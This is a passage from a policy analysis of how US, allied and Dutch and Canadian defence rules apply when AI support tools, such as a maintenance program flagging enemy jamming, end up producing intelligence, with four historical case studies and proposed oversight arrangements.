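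One exclusion in the directive applies to AI that a larger department supplies to an intelligence agency within it, provided that the agency does not use the AI for intelligence or host it on an intelligence network. The directive therefore does not cover a DIA clerk who drafts a leave request on GenAI.mil, but it does cover a DIA analyst who asks the same chatbot about enemy air defences, because that use is for intelligence. It does not cover an army supply officer who types the analyst's exact question, since the supply section does not belong to the intelligence community.

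ICD 505 also has an uncertain future. Its risk rules incorporate a presidential memorandum and a framework from October 2024, and President Trump has since rescinded the memorandum. The duties to label AI output and establish accountability do not depend on either document, so they seem to remain in force until ODNI rewrites the directive.

### The 2024 framework and its replacement

The 2024 framework accompanied President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25. The framework prohibited some national security uses of AI and set out steps to protect people's rights in others, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, an article by the privacy advocacy group EPIC.

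One prohibition bears directly on the jamming example. Agencies could not circulate reports or intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without clearly warning readers of this. The wording included ordinary reports, so a logistics section might have had to comply. The prohibition might not have worked, however, because a logistics officer could have added a sentence about late deliveries and said that the report was no longer based solely on AI. The Brennan Center also notes that agencies had broad discretion to waive the memorandum's safeguards, for instance where these would have impeded critical operations.

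NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but it presumably rescinded that too, since the framework was a companion to the memorandum.

The new memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, and it calls for testing. It holds commanders accountable for avoiding censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and for respecting Americans' civil liberties and privacy. A commander who relied on a bad estimate of a foreign army therefore would not breach the accountability clause.

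The White House wants agencies to choose AI that is "optimized for [its] intended use", but also to make the technology available across the national security agencies "to support multiple missions where possible". Sharing a good tool saves money and time, but someone should test it again for each new mission. The memorandum orders new testing methods within 120 days, but it does not require a new approval each time a tool is transferred.

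It also orders a new policy on the governance of AI in "national security systems", due by the end of September 2026. Federal law defines that term to include systems critical to military missions but exclude routine administrative and business applications, such as logistics. A supply tool that handles classified data would probably still qualify, but a tool for unclassified repair records might not. The policy could therefore leave out the software most likely to lack intelligence supervision. The civilian government's AI rules would then apply, but their strictest requirements are for uses with significant effects on people's rights or safety, and an official would have to realise that a fault log could have such effects.

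### A rule for press offices

The Department of Defense has written detailed AI rules for some of its functions. Instruction 5400.19, which covers AI in public affairs, took effect in July 2025 and states that it does not apply to any other activity.

Before a press office uses generative AI to write something for the public, it must have a plan that identifies who will review and verify the output. If AI created the central content of a product that concerns national security or sensitive operations, the office must tell readers so. The office must also record in the file how much staff used AI and that a person reviewed the result. Staff must report new and unexpected outputs, along with the prompts that caused them, to the offices that oversee AI.

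A press release saying that jamming had delayed a convoy would therefore need a named reviewer and perhaps a notice about AI, while an internal report to the commander with the same claim would need neither. The difference arises because the public-affairs instruction exists to protect the department's credibility with the public, which could suffer lasting damage from a false press release. But a commander who believes a false report can lose lorries, and the public-affairs rules show that the department knows how to assign a reviewer and record the origin of a text.

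The September 2026 rules on AI-written software are similarly narrow in scope. MeriTalk reports that software teams must keep a record of significant datasets as well as models, so that others can trace the AI components. That record might help someone find out what a maintenance tool learned from, but it would not show who was using the tool's judgements.

### The January 2026 strategy and its waivers

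On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) sent its new AI strategy to senior leaders, the combatant commanders and the heads of defence agencies. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and may waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI.

An official account, Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, describes a team in the office of the under secretary for research and engineering that has the same power and can also refer delays to the deputy secretary. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats barriers to data sharing, permission to operate, testing and contracting as "operational risks". Slow approval can be a risk when troops need the software, but a waiver also removes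 a chance to ask what the tool is for.

The limits of the waiver power are less clear than the phrase "any non-statutory requirement" suggests. A board in the Defense Department cannot set aside an executive order or a directive from the Director of National Intelligence, and it presumably cannot by itself change procedures that the Attorney General approved. It can more plausibly waive the department's own instructions. If so, the protections for Americans are legally more secure than the rule that extends ICD 203 to command headquarters, because that rule appears only in a department instruction. Neither account mentions a waiver of analytic standards, and officials would have little reason to seek one just to deliver software faster.

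Congress can impose a requirement that the board cannot waive. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which requires a team from across the department to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. The standard's usefulness for support tools will depend on whether the team tests a model only on its stated job or also on the other questions users ask it.

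The Responsible AI tenets of 2021, which according to KJZZ encourage real-time monitoring, need no waiver, because they are only a memo.

### The jamming example under each text

The table applies these texts to the maintenance tool that put "probable jamming" on a dashboard in the logistics section (J4).

| Text | Does it apply? | Reason or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | The tool is not a weapon. |
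| Executive Order 12333, Directive 5240.01 and Manual 5240.01 | Perhaps, with little effect | Even if the estimate counts as an intelligence activity, the fault records hold no private information about Americans. |
| Directive 5148.13 | Only if somebody recognises a problem | Staff must report a questionable intelligence activity, but this looks like a repair message. |
| Directive 5200.27 | No | The records concern the department's own lorries. |
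| ICD 203 | Not to the J4 | It binds the intelligence community. |
| Instruction 3115.17 | To the J2 | The J4 is a customer for intelligence. |
| ICD 505 | Not while only the J4 uses the tool | It would apply if an intelligence agency adopted the tool for intelligence work. |
| 2024 framework | No longer | It might have required a warning that the report came from AI. |
| NSPM-11 | In general terms | It calls for reliable AI, but its accountability clause is about civil liberties. |
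| January 2026 strategy | Yes, as a push for speed | Its board can waive some of the department's checks. |
| Instruction 5400.19 | Only to a press office | It would apply if the office used AI to write publicly about the jamming. |

The rules on analysis take effect when the intelligence staff (J2) enters "jamming reported, northern route" in its summary. By then the source is a line in a logistics report, and the J2's analyst may not know that the claim came from a maintenance tool. The rules apply even less to the symbol on the commander's map, because no intelligence analyst handled it.

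A careful analyst might instead call the J4, learn about the receivers, and mark the claim as doubtful. ICD 203 gives the analyst a reason to call, but no rule gives the logistics officer a reason to call first.

### Budgets and committees in Congress

Congressional committees divide intelligence oversight largely by budget. The National Intelligence Program funds work that serves the whole government, and the Military Intelligence Program funds intelligence that serves mainly the armed forces. Instruction 3115.17 puts the head of DIA in charge of funding for analysts under both programs.

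The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the national programme. The House intelligence and armed services committees share oversight of the military programme, while in the Senate it belongs mainly to the Armed Services Committee. The appropriations committees decide how much money each programme gets.

The department buys maintenance software from ordinary accounts for operations, procurement or research, not through either programme. The armed services and appropriations committees handle those accounts. If the software begins to estimate enemy jamming, its funding stays there, so no new line appears in an intelligence budget to prompt a question from the intelligence committees. Their staff have the most practice in asking how analysts reached a judgement.

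The division is not complete, because some members sit on both kinds of committee and the armed services committees can ask about any military system. The law also requires the executive branch to keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, whatever the source of funding. But officials can report only what they recognise as an intelligence activity, and a committee that receives a budget request for "predictive maintenance" has no reason to suspect that it involves intelligence.

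### British, NATO, Australian and Canadian policy

Britain comes closest to a general rule. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, published in November 2024, covers AI throughout defence, from office software to weapons, and makes senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for it. A British maintenance tool should therefore have a responsible officer even though it is neither a weapon nor an intelligence system. That officer considers whether the tool is safe, lawful and dependable. Britain's standards for intelligence assessment are separate, so the officer might approve a dependable tool without examining the assessments it produces about an enemy.

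NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing within those uses, but member states have to turn the principles into their own rules. Australia's 2024 policy on AI in government exempts the defence portfolio. Canada's directive on automated decisions is binding. However, it covers administrative decisions about people, such as those on benefit applications, and the AI strategy that Canada's armed forces issued in 2024 mainly sets goals.

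### Whether the existing rules are enough

A commander answers for everything the staff does, including what it does with software. The department's AI ethical principles of 2020, which Directive 3000.09 reproduces, apply to support tools as well as weapons. Under these principles, personnel remain responsible for the AI they develop and use, AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and engineers must test it within those uses. On this view, a maintenance tool that reports enemy jamming already violates the principles if nobody has tested it for that purpose, and the department needs to enforce them rather than issue another directive.

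Several intelligence rules also apply to an activity regardless of which unit carries it out. Manual 5240.01 covers units outside intelligence when they conduct intelligence activities under the department's authority. Instruction 3115.17 defines the department's analytic enterprise as all organisations that carry out all-source analysis to produce defence intelligence, without naming them. If a supply agency set up a cell that combined intercepts, imagery and shipping data into a weekly forecast of enemy attacks, these rules would very likely apply even if the agency called the cell a logistics office.

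New rules would also cause problems. Every convoy plan contains some estimate of the enemy, and if each one counted as intelligence, the J2 would have to approve hundreds of trivial estimates, which would delay convoys. Developers might remove "jamming" from the tool's list of causes to avoid the paperwork, and workshops would then go back to replacing receivers that were not broken.

This argument is strong when an office openly sets out to do intelligence work, but much weaker for the amber triangle. A rule that depends on the activity works only if somebody recognises the activity, and the logistics officer sees the triangle as a fault report. Even if the officer recognised it as intelligence work and consulted Manual 5240.01, the relevant rules would mostly concern whether the tool had collected information about Americans. It had not, so the officer could correctly conclude that the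 tool had broken none of those rules, but would still not know whether the enemy was jamming the road. Confusing the protection of citizens with the checking of analysis does practical harm here, because people can mistake compliance with the rules on collection for evidence that the assessment is sound.

Command responsibility has a similar limit. It determines who takes the blame if a convoy goes the wrong way, but a commander looking at a map with 40 symbols cannot check where each one came from and has to rely on a subordinate having done so. The 2020 principles do not specify who should make those checks, or what should happen when a tool goes beyond its defined use.

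The burden of review still matters in designing a better rule. It is a reason not to send every estimate to the J2, but a much weaker reason not to check the few that leave the logistics plan and appear in a commander's briefing. A commander could order such a check today because none of these texts forbids it, but none requires it.

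## Cases in which bodies outside intelligence produced intelligence

Official inquiries have examined at least four cases in which people without an intelligence mandate, or working outside one, produced intelligence that others used. One involved a Pentagon policy office before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and another involved an American system for reporting threats to military bases. The other two involved the Dutch and Canadian armed forces during the COVID-19 pandemic. In all four, people rather than software decided what to collect and whom to tell, so the cases are better evidence of how military organisations handle unauthorised assessments than of how software comes to make them.

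### The policy office and Iraq

The Pentagon's policy office develops defence strategy and is normally a customer for intelligence. After the attacks of September 2001, staff under Douglas Feith, then the under secretary for policy, re-examined intelligence reports for links between Iraq and al-Qaida. In August and September 2002 they presented their conclusions to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, CIA director George Tenet and senior White House staff. They described a much closer relationship in their slides than the intelligence agencies did. For example, they listed a meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and one of the hijackers as a known contact, although the agencies doubted that it had happened.

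Carl Levin, a Democratic senator, documented this work in an October 2004 report. In *Statement of Senator Carl Levin at the Senate Armed Services Committee Briefing*, Levin (2007) described the work's purpose as helping to make the case for war. It is hard to establish how much difference the briefings made, because the government had other reasons for the invasion and the intelligence agencies' own faulty estimate of Iraq's weapons also supported the case for war.

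In September 2005 the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Pat Roberts, asked the Pentagon's Inspector General to investigate whether a unit of the policy office had conducted "unauthorized, unlawful or inappropriate intelligence activities" (*Text Version of DoD IG Report on the Office of Special Plans*, 2007). Levin sent his own request 13 days later. The DoD Office of Inspector General responded in February 2007 with its *Review of Pre-Iraqi War Activities* (2007), which addressed each of Roberts's three terms separately.

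*Unclassified Executive Summary* (2007) reports the Inspector General's finding that the office "developed, produced, and then disseminated alternative intelligence assessments". Some of the assessments' conclusions were inconsistent with the consensus of the intelligence agencies. The work was neither illegal nor unauthorised, since the deputy defense secretary had asked for it. But the Inspector General considered it inappropriate because the briefings were intelligence products and did not clearly show senior officials where they departed from the agencies' consensus.

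The Inspector General found the work inappropriate but not unauthorised, so both critics and defenders could cite the review. The headline of the Defense Department's own news story, *IG Report* (2007), states that the office acted within the law and its authority, and the story describes the review as the third to reach that conclusion. Fox News' *Pentagon Defends Pre-Iraq War Intelligence* reports that Feith called it "bizarre" to reach both findings. His former office, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, had already sent the Inspector General a list of what it considered the draft's key errors. Its *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007) argues that policy staff had been criticising intelligence, as they are entitled to do, and not producing it.

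The finding is less odd than Feith made it sound, because someone whose superior authorised a piece of work can still present the result misleadingly. The policy office also had a reasonable point, because if nobody outside the agencies could question an intelligence estimate, the government would have had even less chance of catching the error about Iraq's weapons. On al-Qaida, however, the agencies' more sceptical view held up better. In 2004 the commission on the September 2001 attacks reported no evidence of a collaborative operational relationship between Iraq and al-Qaida.

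The review led to no sanctions or new rules. The Inspector General made no recommendations, reasoning that the creation of the Director of National Intelligence and closer cooperation with the Pentagon's intelligence chief had made a repeat much less likely. Outsiders could examine the evidence in detail only after Levin released a declassified version of the review, which runs to 121 pages according to beSpacific's *DOD OIG Releases Review of Pre-Iraqi War Activities*.

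### Threat reports that came to include protesters

In May 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, then the deputy defense secretary, told the armed forces to use a common form, the Threat and Local Observation Notice (TALON), to report possible threats to their people and bases in the United States. A document that the Department of Defense (2009) released lists seven criteria for filing one, including non-specific threats, suspected surveillance of a base, and attempts to draw information out of staff.

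The reports went to local commanders, others responsible for the security of bases, and the Counterintelligence Field Activity (CIFA), a Pentagon agency that entered them in a database, analysed them and shared them. The department described the information as "non-validated", meaning that it consisted of observations nobody had yet checked. *No Real Threat*, a report by the American Civil Liberties Union, says that civilians could also submit observations and that the database recorded whether CIFA considered each threat credible.

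The case fits this category only in part, because CIFA was a counterintelligence agency. The people who filed the reports worked outside intelligence, and their job was to protect bases.

In December 2005, NBC obtained a 400-page list of "suspicious incidents" from the Defense Department's TALON database, according to *Pentagon Will Review Database on U.S. Citizens*. Some entries concerned protests and demonstrations. The department reviewed the database that month and deleted many reports. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo asked for an investigation, which led to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The Threat and Local Observation Notice (TALON) Report Program* (2007).

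The investigators examined 1,131 of the deleted reports. According to the passage quoted in emptywheel's *75 out of 1131* (2007), a critical blog post, 263 of them were about protests and demonstrations, and 157 of those described events that took place. Seventy-five cases involved arrests, required court appearances, violence, destruction or police intervention. The Inspector General took these 75 cases as proof that commanders needed such reports.

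That is a generous reading. The 75 cases are 29 per cent of the reports on protests and 7 per cent of all the deleted reports, and the category is very wide. It would include a sit-in that ended with the police carrying people away, even if nobody had threatened a base. A commander might still want to know about it so as to send staff through another gate. But the system was meant to find signs of foreign terrorism, and the figures do not show that any of the 75 protests was connected with it.

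SourceWatch's page *The Threat and Local Observation Notice (TALON) Report Program* lists the Inspector General's legal conclusions. The reports did not breach the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, because staff had written them for law enforcement and force protection and not as part of an intelligence operation. Directive 5200.27, which governs components outside intelligence, did apply, and it required each report to be reviewed within 90 days to decide whether to keep it. CIFA had not carried out those reviews. The investigators could not tell whether Northern Command, the headquarters for the defence of North America, had done so, because it had deleted its TALON reports.

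The department closed the system on 17 September 2007. The Department of Defense's *DoD to Implement Interim Threat Reporting Procedures* (2007) announced that the department would keep a record copy of the data and send new threat reports to the FBI's Guardian system until it had a replacement. Route Fifty's *DOD pulls plug on Talon database* (2007) reports that the replacement had no timetable. CIFA closed in 2008, and the Defense Intelligence Agency took over its work.

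### The Dutch army's pandemic reports

The Dutch army's Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC) is the best-documented case and the one closest to logistics. The army's commander ordered its creation on 19 March 2020, as the Netherlands was shutting down. It belonged to the army's support command, which has about 5,000 staff and includes the logistics units. An independent commission under Harm Brouwer, the Onderzoekscommissie LIMC, later interviewed about 40 people and went through the internal e-mails for its report, *Grondslag gezocht* (roughly "Seeking a legal basis", 2023).

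The army commander gave the centre a fairly narrow task, which was to help the army understand the situation, within existing rules, so that it could assist civil authorities. A day later the head of the support command ordered the centre to supply products for civilian as well as military decisions and to operate as an experimental unit. The armed forces had wanted for some years to try out "information-driven operations", in which they would gather and use information as a means of fighting, and the pandemic gave them a chance to do so.

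The centre issued its first report on 25 March. Early reports covered infections by region and the number of patients in each hospital's intensive care unit. From April the centre also wrote about arson at 5G phone masts, pressure on food banks and whether young people were obeying the restrictions. In June it started a separate weekly report on disinformation, including stories about Bill Gates. It issued special reports on a demonstration in The Hague and, in August, on a second wave of infections, which it called highly probable based on a statistical model. In eight months it produced 87 reports, and 151 people worked there in total.

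The recipients relied on these reports and asked for them. In late August the mailing list had 94 addressees, including several ministries, the national police, the counterterrorism coordinator and the fire service. The Onderzoekscommissie LIMC acknowledged that the information on hospitals had been useful to civil authorities when nobody had an overview.

In February 2020, before the centre existed, an army lawyer advised the head of the support command that collecting intelligence from open sources required a task and powers that the command did not have, and that only the minister could grant them. From soon after the centre opened until the autumn, the army looked for a civil authority to formally request its help, because such a request would have supplied the missing legal basis. It approached the counterterrorism coordinator, the police and the regional safety authorities without success,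 while the centre continued to publish.

The lawyers who had objected, the privacy specialists and the ministry's sceptical policy officials were not on the mailing list. Some of them believed the army was still only planning such work, until July, when an official at the interior ministry passed one of the disinformation reports to a colleague at defence. Their concerns led to a meeting, but the army put it off until 26 August because of the summer holidays. The centre stopped sending its reports outside the ministry at about that time.

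Later in July, senior officials also read a newspaper article about the Canadian army's use of similar methods and asked whether the Dutch forces were doing anything like it. They were told that the Dutch forces were not trying to influence people at home, as the Canadians had. This reply did not address the Dutch centre's lack of authority to collect and analyse information.

The newspaper NRC revealed the centre's work to the public on 15 November 2020, reporting in its headline that the defence ministry was monitoring the country's own population. The minister, Ank Bijleveld, halted the centre's collection and analysis on 27 November. According to the Dutch magazine Computable, the ministry's data protection officer reported in March 2021 that the centre had processed personal data without a legal basis, and the minister accepted the criticism. In May 2021 she apologised in parliament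 to the people whose statements the centre had collected.

The Onderzoekscommissie LIMC went further than the data protection officer. It concluded that the army had been entitled to set up the centre but had no legal basis for the centre's activities, even those that involved no personal data. The Dutch constitution gives the government command of the armed forces, so an army that starts to work for civil authorities without the government's approval has deployed itself. The commission called this unlawful without qualification.

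Some in the army had argued that there was no deployment because the centre was only helping the army prepare, and any force needs to understand its surroundings before it acts. The commission rejected this because the reports had gone to outside organisations from the start and partly answered their questions. It also could not readily see why the army needed information about Bill Gates to support hospitals.

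The commission gave four connected reasons why nobody stepped in earlier. The operational staff were too far from the lawyers, and the army headquarters in Utrecht was too far from the ministry in The Hague. Commanders did not take unwelcome legal advice seriously enough. The crisis left people little time to be careful. Finally, the law's distinctions between peace and war, and between preparing and deploying, fit poorly with constant online disinformation. The commission's first lesson was that the armed forces never deploy themselves.

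### The centre's monitoring software

Software did part of the analysis in the Dutch case. One analyst at the centre used a commercial tool to monitor news sites and comments on organisations' Facebook pages. The analyst chose the sources and entered search terms. The tool then summarised the comments, for example as a cloud of frequent words or a rating of the mood as positive, negative or neutral.

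The analyst never saw the personal data behind these summaries. Any tool that reads Facebook comments processes personal data, but after an unrecorded conversation with the army's privacy staff, people at the centre came to believe that this one did not. Researchers working for the commission estimated that the scale of the processing was limited, but they could not measure it because nobody had preserved the tool's data. They could count names only in the reports, where 50 people appeared a total of 104 times. Most were politicians, officials, researchers or others who had taken part in public debate.

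### Dutch law since the inquiry

The commission also identified a legal gap that would remain after the centre closed. Army units that expect to work with online information in wartime need to practise, and practising on real material involves personal data. The Dutch law that implements European data protection rules exempts the intelligence services. It also exempts the armed forces when the minister so decides with a view to deploying them, but neither exemption covers units training at home.

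Bart van den Bosch, a retired colonel and lawyer who studied the question for the commission, described three possible solutions. Parliament could pass a new law, perhaps a general act on the armed forces. The government could widen the exception for deployments to include some kinds of preparation. Or the army could place its staff temporarily with the military intelligence service, where they would practise under the intelligence act of 2017. He considered this last option the most realistic in the short term. Widening the exception had a weakness, because its details are in a ministerial regulation and the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, had objected in November 2022 that such exceptions belong in an act of parliament.

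The minister sent the commission's findings to parliament with a letter, *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2023). In a debate two weeks later, the state secretary for defence promised to explain how the cabinet would respond to the advice to legislate on personal data. According to a ministry note, this explanation was to accompany a policy paper on information-driven operations, which the ministry had promised for the first half of 2023.

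By 2024 the Ministerie van Defensie was discussing a further expert study. It told parliament that the study's first conclusion was that the constitution gives the armed forces a broad task of being ready for many kinds of deployment. This task does not settle whether the armed forces may process personal data, because the commission had held that readiness alone can never be a basis for doing so.

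The ministry has since drafted a Defence Readiness Act (*Wet op de defensiegereedheid*) with provisions on personal data in training. It is unconfirmed whether parliament has passed the bill, because the letters of 2023 and 2024 predate it. If it becomes law, it could settle when a Dutch unit may read Facebook comments, but it would not necessarily set standards for the conclusions the unit draws from them.

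### The Canadian teams

In the spring of 2020, the Canadian Armed Forces sent soldiers to help in care homes as part of a domestic mission called Operation Laser. Several units had the job of finding out what the public thought of this work so that commanders could plan around it. An internal review by the military's intelligence command found that three of these units broke its intelligence-gathering rules between March and July. *How Canadian military members violated intelligence-gathering rules during COVID-19* (Burke, 2026) describes the review, which the Defence Department released to CBC News more than four years after the broadcaster asked for it.

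The Precision Information Team belonged to an army division in the Toronto area and had no background in intelligence. Its members went through Twitter, Reddit, Instagram and Facebook from home. They used their own computers because the military did not have enough laptops and secure connections. They collected information about Canadians that neither the government nor the chief of the defence staff had explicitly requested, and broke the rules by not deleting it promptly.

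The team also followed the Black Lives Matter movement, at first to learn whether protests in southern Ontario might disrupt the mission or endanger soldiers at nearby bases. The reviewers accepted that purpose but found that some of the team's products went beyond it, making "a clear nexus" with the mission's needs hard to see. According to a press account, *Military leaders saw pandemic as unique opportunity to test propaganda techniques*, the military compiled data on peaceful gatherings and on the movement's leaders. Organisers replied that they had held no gatherings outside care homes.

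Another team, under the headquarters for joint operations, wrote more than 50 reports on topics such as political debate about the pandemic and misinformation. Its members had orders to set up special accounts to watch "key regional actors", but they deliberately ignored the orders and used their personal accounts. When they took screenshots of politicians' statements, they did not log the information about Canadians that the screenshots contained. None of the three units concealed its identity online or carried out the required risk assessment.

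The reviewers' most striking finding is that members had gathered intelligence without knowing it was intelligence. By 2020 the Canadian military had a single directive on information about citizens, but a team that thought it was doing opinion research had little reason to look for it. NSICOP, a committee of members of parliament and senators that reviews security agencies, records in *Treatment of Information About Canadians Before the CANCIT Functional Directive* that the policy had once been scattered among separate documents for different intelligence disciplines.

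The *Ottawa Citizen* revealed the data gathering and a related plan to influence public opinion. General Jonathan Vance, then chief of the defence staff, gave an oral order to stop the influence campaign in April 2020, but some activities continued for another six months until he put the order in writing. A military spokesman later conceded to VICE, in *Conspiracy Theorists Are Salivating Over a Canadian Military Psy-Op Report*, that the affair had damaged the forces' reputation, and said new direction had been issued.

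Observers disagree about how much blame the members deserve. Wesley Wark, a Canadian national security specialist, told Burke that the operation was amateurish and should never have existed. Brett Boudreau, a retired colonel who worked in military public affairs, thinks the breaches were unwitting and came from outdated policies, poor organisation and home working. He alleges wilful negligence only in the larger effort to change how the military communicates. His explanation fits the Toronto team better than the team that disregarded an order.

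Canada has not passed the law that NSICOP recommended in 2020 to govern the military's intelligence work, and Wark says that a "legal vacuum" remains. In November 2026 another watchdog, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, found that the military does have legal authority to collect publicly available information for intelligence. The two positions are compatible because Canadian defence intelligence rests largely on the government's traditional prerogative rather than on a statute that defines its limits. The agency also found that the military does not systematically record which approved operation each piece of online collection serves, according to Global News' *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities*. The reviewers of the 2020 teams also had trouble finding the link between online collection and approved operations.

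### The four cases compared

| | Policy office | TALON | Dutch centre | Canadian teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised task | Advice on defence policy | Reports of threats to bases | Helping the army understand the pandemic | Public opinion on a relief mission |
| What they produced | Briefings on Iraq and al-Qaida | Unchecked reports, some on protests | 87 reports, on hospitals and later on disinformation | Reports on political debate and activists |
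| Main recipients | Defense secretary, CIA director, White House staff | Commanders, CIFA, other agencies | Up to 94 addressees inside and outside the ministry | Commanders of the mission |
| First public exposure | Senator's report, 2004 | NBC, 2005 | NRC, 2020 | *Ottawa Citizen*, 2020 |
| Finding on legality | Legal and authorised | No breach of surveillance law, but a breach of the rule on keeping data | No legal basis | Breach of military directives |
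| Finding on conduct | Inappropriate, because the briefings hid disagreement | Staff kept reports without checking the need for them | Commanders discounted legal warnings | Too little training and oversight |
| Consequence | No recommendations | Closed in 2007 | Halted in 2020, followed by work on new law | New direction, but no statute |

### How far the analogy holds

The Canadian team in Toronto is the case most like that of the logistics officer who sees "probable jamming" on a maintenance dashboard. Its members had a genuine task, went a little beyond it, and did not recognise the result as intelligence. Software makes that mistake easier, because the logistics officer was looking for broken receivers, while the Canadians knew they were looking for information about people outside the military.

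The Dutch commission had to decide when an army's understanding of its own situation becomes intelligence, and much the same question arises when a convoy planner estimates the risk of ambush. The commission looked at who had asked for the reports and who received them. An estimate that the logistics staff (J4) use for their own convoys would resemble the legitimate preparation that the army claimed to be doing. A jamming symbol shown in the commander's briefing is being used outside the plan it was made for, as the Dutch reports were. The comparison is loose because the commission was applying Dutch constitutional law on the use of the army at home, and a map symbol in a war zone does not raise that issue.

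Authority was unclear in different ways in the four cases, and the differences matter for a support tool. Feith's staff had an order from above and still misled their readers, which suggests that a commander's approval would not by itself make a maintenance tool's threat estimates fit to use. Because TALON was classed as force protection, it fell outside surveillance law and under a directive whose deadline CIFA then missed. A logistics tool has a similar status, but hardly any rules govern the quality of its assessments.

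The inquiries offer limited lessons about quality checks, since none was mainly concerned with whether the assessments were true. The Inspector General compared the Iraq briefings with the agencies' consensus, which can also be wrong. The Dutch centre's forecast of a second wave was correct, since infections rose again that autumn, but it had no more legal basis than the reports on Bill Gates. Recipients could not easily tell good work from bad, and that lesson carries over to AI tools. The White House staff did not see clearly where the briefings departed from the agencies' view, and base commanders received TALON reports that nobody had validated.

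The Dutch monitoring tool is the only software in these cases known to have stood between the evidence and the analyst. Like the amber triangle, it gave its user a conclusion without the material behind it, and the user's colleagues misunderstood what it did. The case shows that a summary can hide its basis from the person who passes it on. It is not an example of a tool drifting into a new role, because the centre bought it to measure opinion and used it for that purpose.

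Discovery was slow in most of the cases. More than two years passed between the Iraq briefings and Levin's report, and about two and a half between Wolfowitz's order and NBC's story. The Dutch centre lasted eight months. The Canadian activities reached the newspapers within months, but the internal review took almost six years to become public. Journalists were the first to expose the problem in three cases and a senator was in one, so a routine audit was not first in any of them.

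Late discovery would probably be a worse problem with a support tool. In three of the four cases, a military watched its own citizens, who could complain to newspapers, lawyers and elected representatives. If a fault log wrongly showed an adversary jamming a road, the adversary would have no similar way to complain. The error would harm the soldiers sent the wrong way, who would have no reason to connect it with a maintenance program.

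Feith's staff wanted to challenge the agencies, and Dutch commanders wanted to try out a new way of operating and pressed on when lawyers objected. A maintenance tool has no such motives. This removes one cause of trouble but also a safeguard, because an ambitious office tends to attract opponents. The Dutch lawyers warned repeatedly that the centre lacked authority, but people are unlikely to send a similar warning about a new category in a maintenance tool's list of faults.

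Investigators would also have to work differently. The Dutch commission could ask 40 people what they had known and intended, but asking a maintenance model why it flagged possible jamming would not be useful. A complete log of the model's inputs and outputs might be more reliable than anyone's memory of a meeting, but only if somebody had kept it. The Dutch did not preserve their tool's data even after the press and parliament had taken an interest.

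The four cases also do not indicate how often bodies outside intelligence produce intelligence. They are on record because a reporter or a politician pursued them, and cases that upset nobody would not have been recorded.

The activity would be harder to stop in one respect, because a force cannot switch off the program that keeps its lorries running. The Dutch minister could halt the centre's work with one decision, and the Pentagon could send its threat reports to the FBI instead. But a developer who learned that the jamming estimate was reaching the commander could take it off the dashboard in an afternoon, whereas the Canadian general needed six months and a second order.

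## Oversight arrangements that might close the gap

Removing the jamming estimate from the dashboard would end the confusion, but the commander would lose a warning that has about an even chance of being right. A better arrangement would keep the warning, show readers where it came from, and make somebody responsible for checking it. No government appears to have written rules for exactly this purpose, but armed forces could adapt six arrangements that exist, or that researchers have proposed, for weapons, intelligence agencies and civilian software. These are rules that depend on the content of an output, new approval when a tool's use changes, labels with referral to the intelligence staff (J2), limits on data, intelligence oversight that extends to support units, and outside inspection.

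### The Defense Department's case for speed

All of these arrangements would add delays, which the department's leaders are trying to remove. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the January 2026 strategy memo that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence act by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, describes the goal as making "better decisions faster". According to ExecutiveGov, he said that flexible contracts and online marketplaces had cut the time needed to choose a vendor "from months to single-digit days". The department is also reviewing the 18-month wait for permission to run software on its networks, during which troops must use older tools.

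In *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the department's own National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) write that checking whether a tool works in real conditions takes some of the time the tool saves, at least at first, so a force in a hurry will be tempted to skip the checks. They argue that errors can then compound, because commanders judge the results through the same system that advised them. This problem arose when the J2's summary seemed to confirm the jamming estimate.

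How much a review wastes depends mostly on how long it takes. Suppose that adding "jamming" to the maintenance tool's list of causes would save a workshop from replacing ten sound receivers a week. The workshop would needlessly replace 20 receivers during a two-week review and about 780 during an 18-month one. The officials' argument is therefore strong against the 18-month review but fairly weak against the two-week one. Congress could also shorten the wait without removing the check. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the Senate's defence bill would standardise and modernise one security approval process across the services.

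### Rules triggered by the content of an output

Rules for "weapons" or "intelligence systems" don't cover the maintenance tool because it isn't labelled as either. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) propose basing rules on a system's behaviour instead. Their paper is about weapons, and they object to labels such as "fully autonomous" because the same weapon may need a human's permission on one mission and not on the next.

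Under the proposed test, a military system would receive extra oversight if it met two criteria. First, it would have to rely on machine-learning methods, such as neural networks, that carry particular risks, including getting worse after deployment or failing in unfamiliar conditions. Second, it would have to contribute, with some autonomy, to targeting or to decisions or advice on lethal force. Having a human supervisor would not exempt a system, so the test covers software that only advises a commander.

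The maintenance tool would probably meet neither criterion. It uses no machine learning, only a line of arithmetic with probabilities its developers chose, and it gives a workshop advice about receivers. But its figure of 69 per cent would mislead a commander just as much as the same figure from a neural network.

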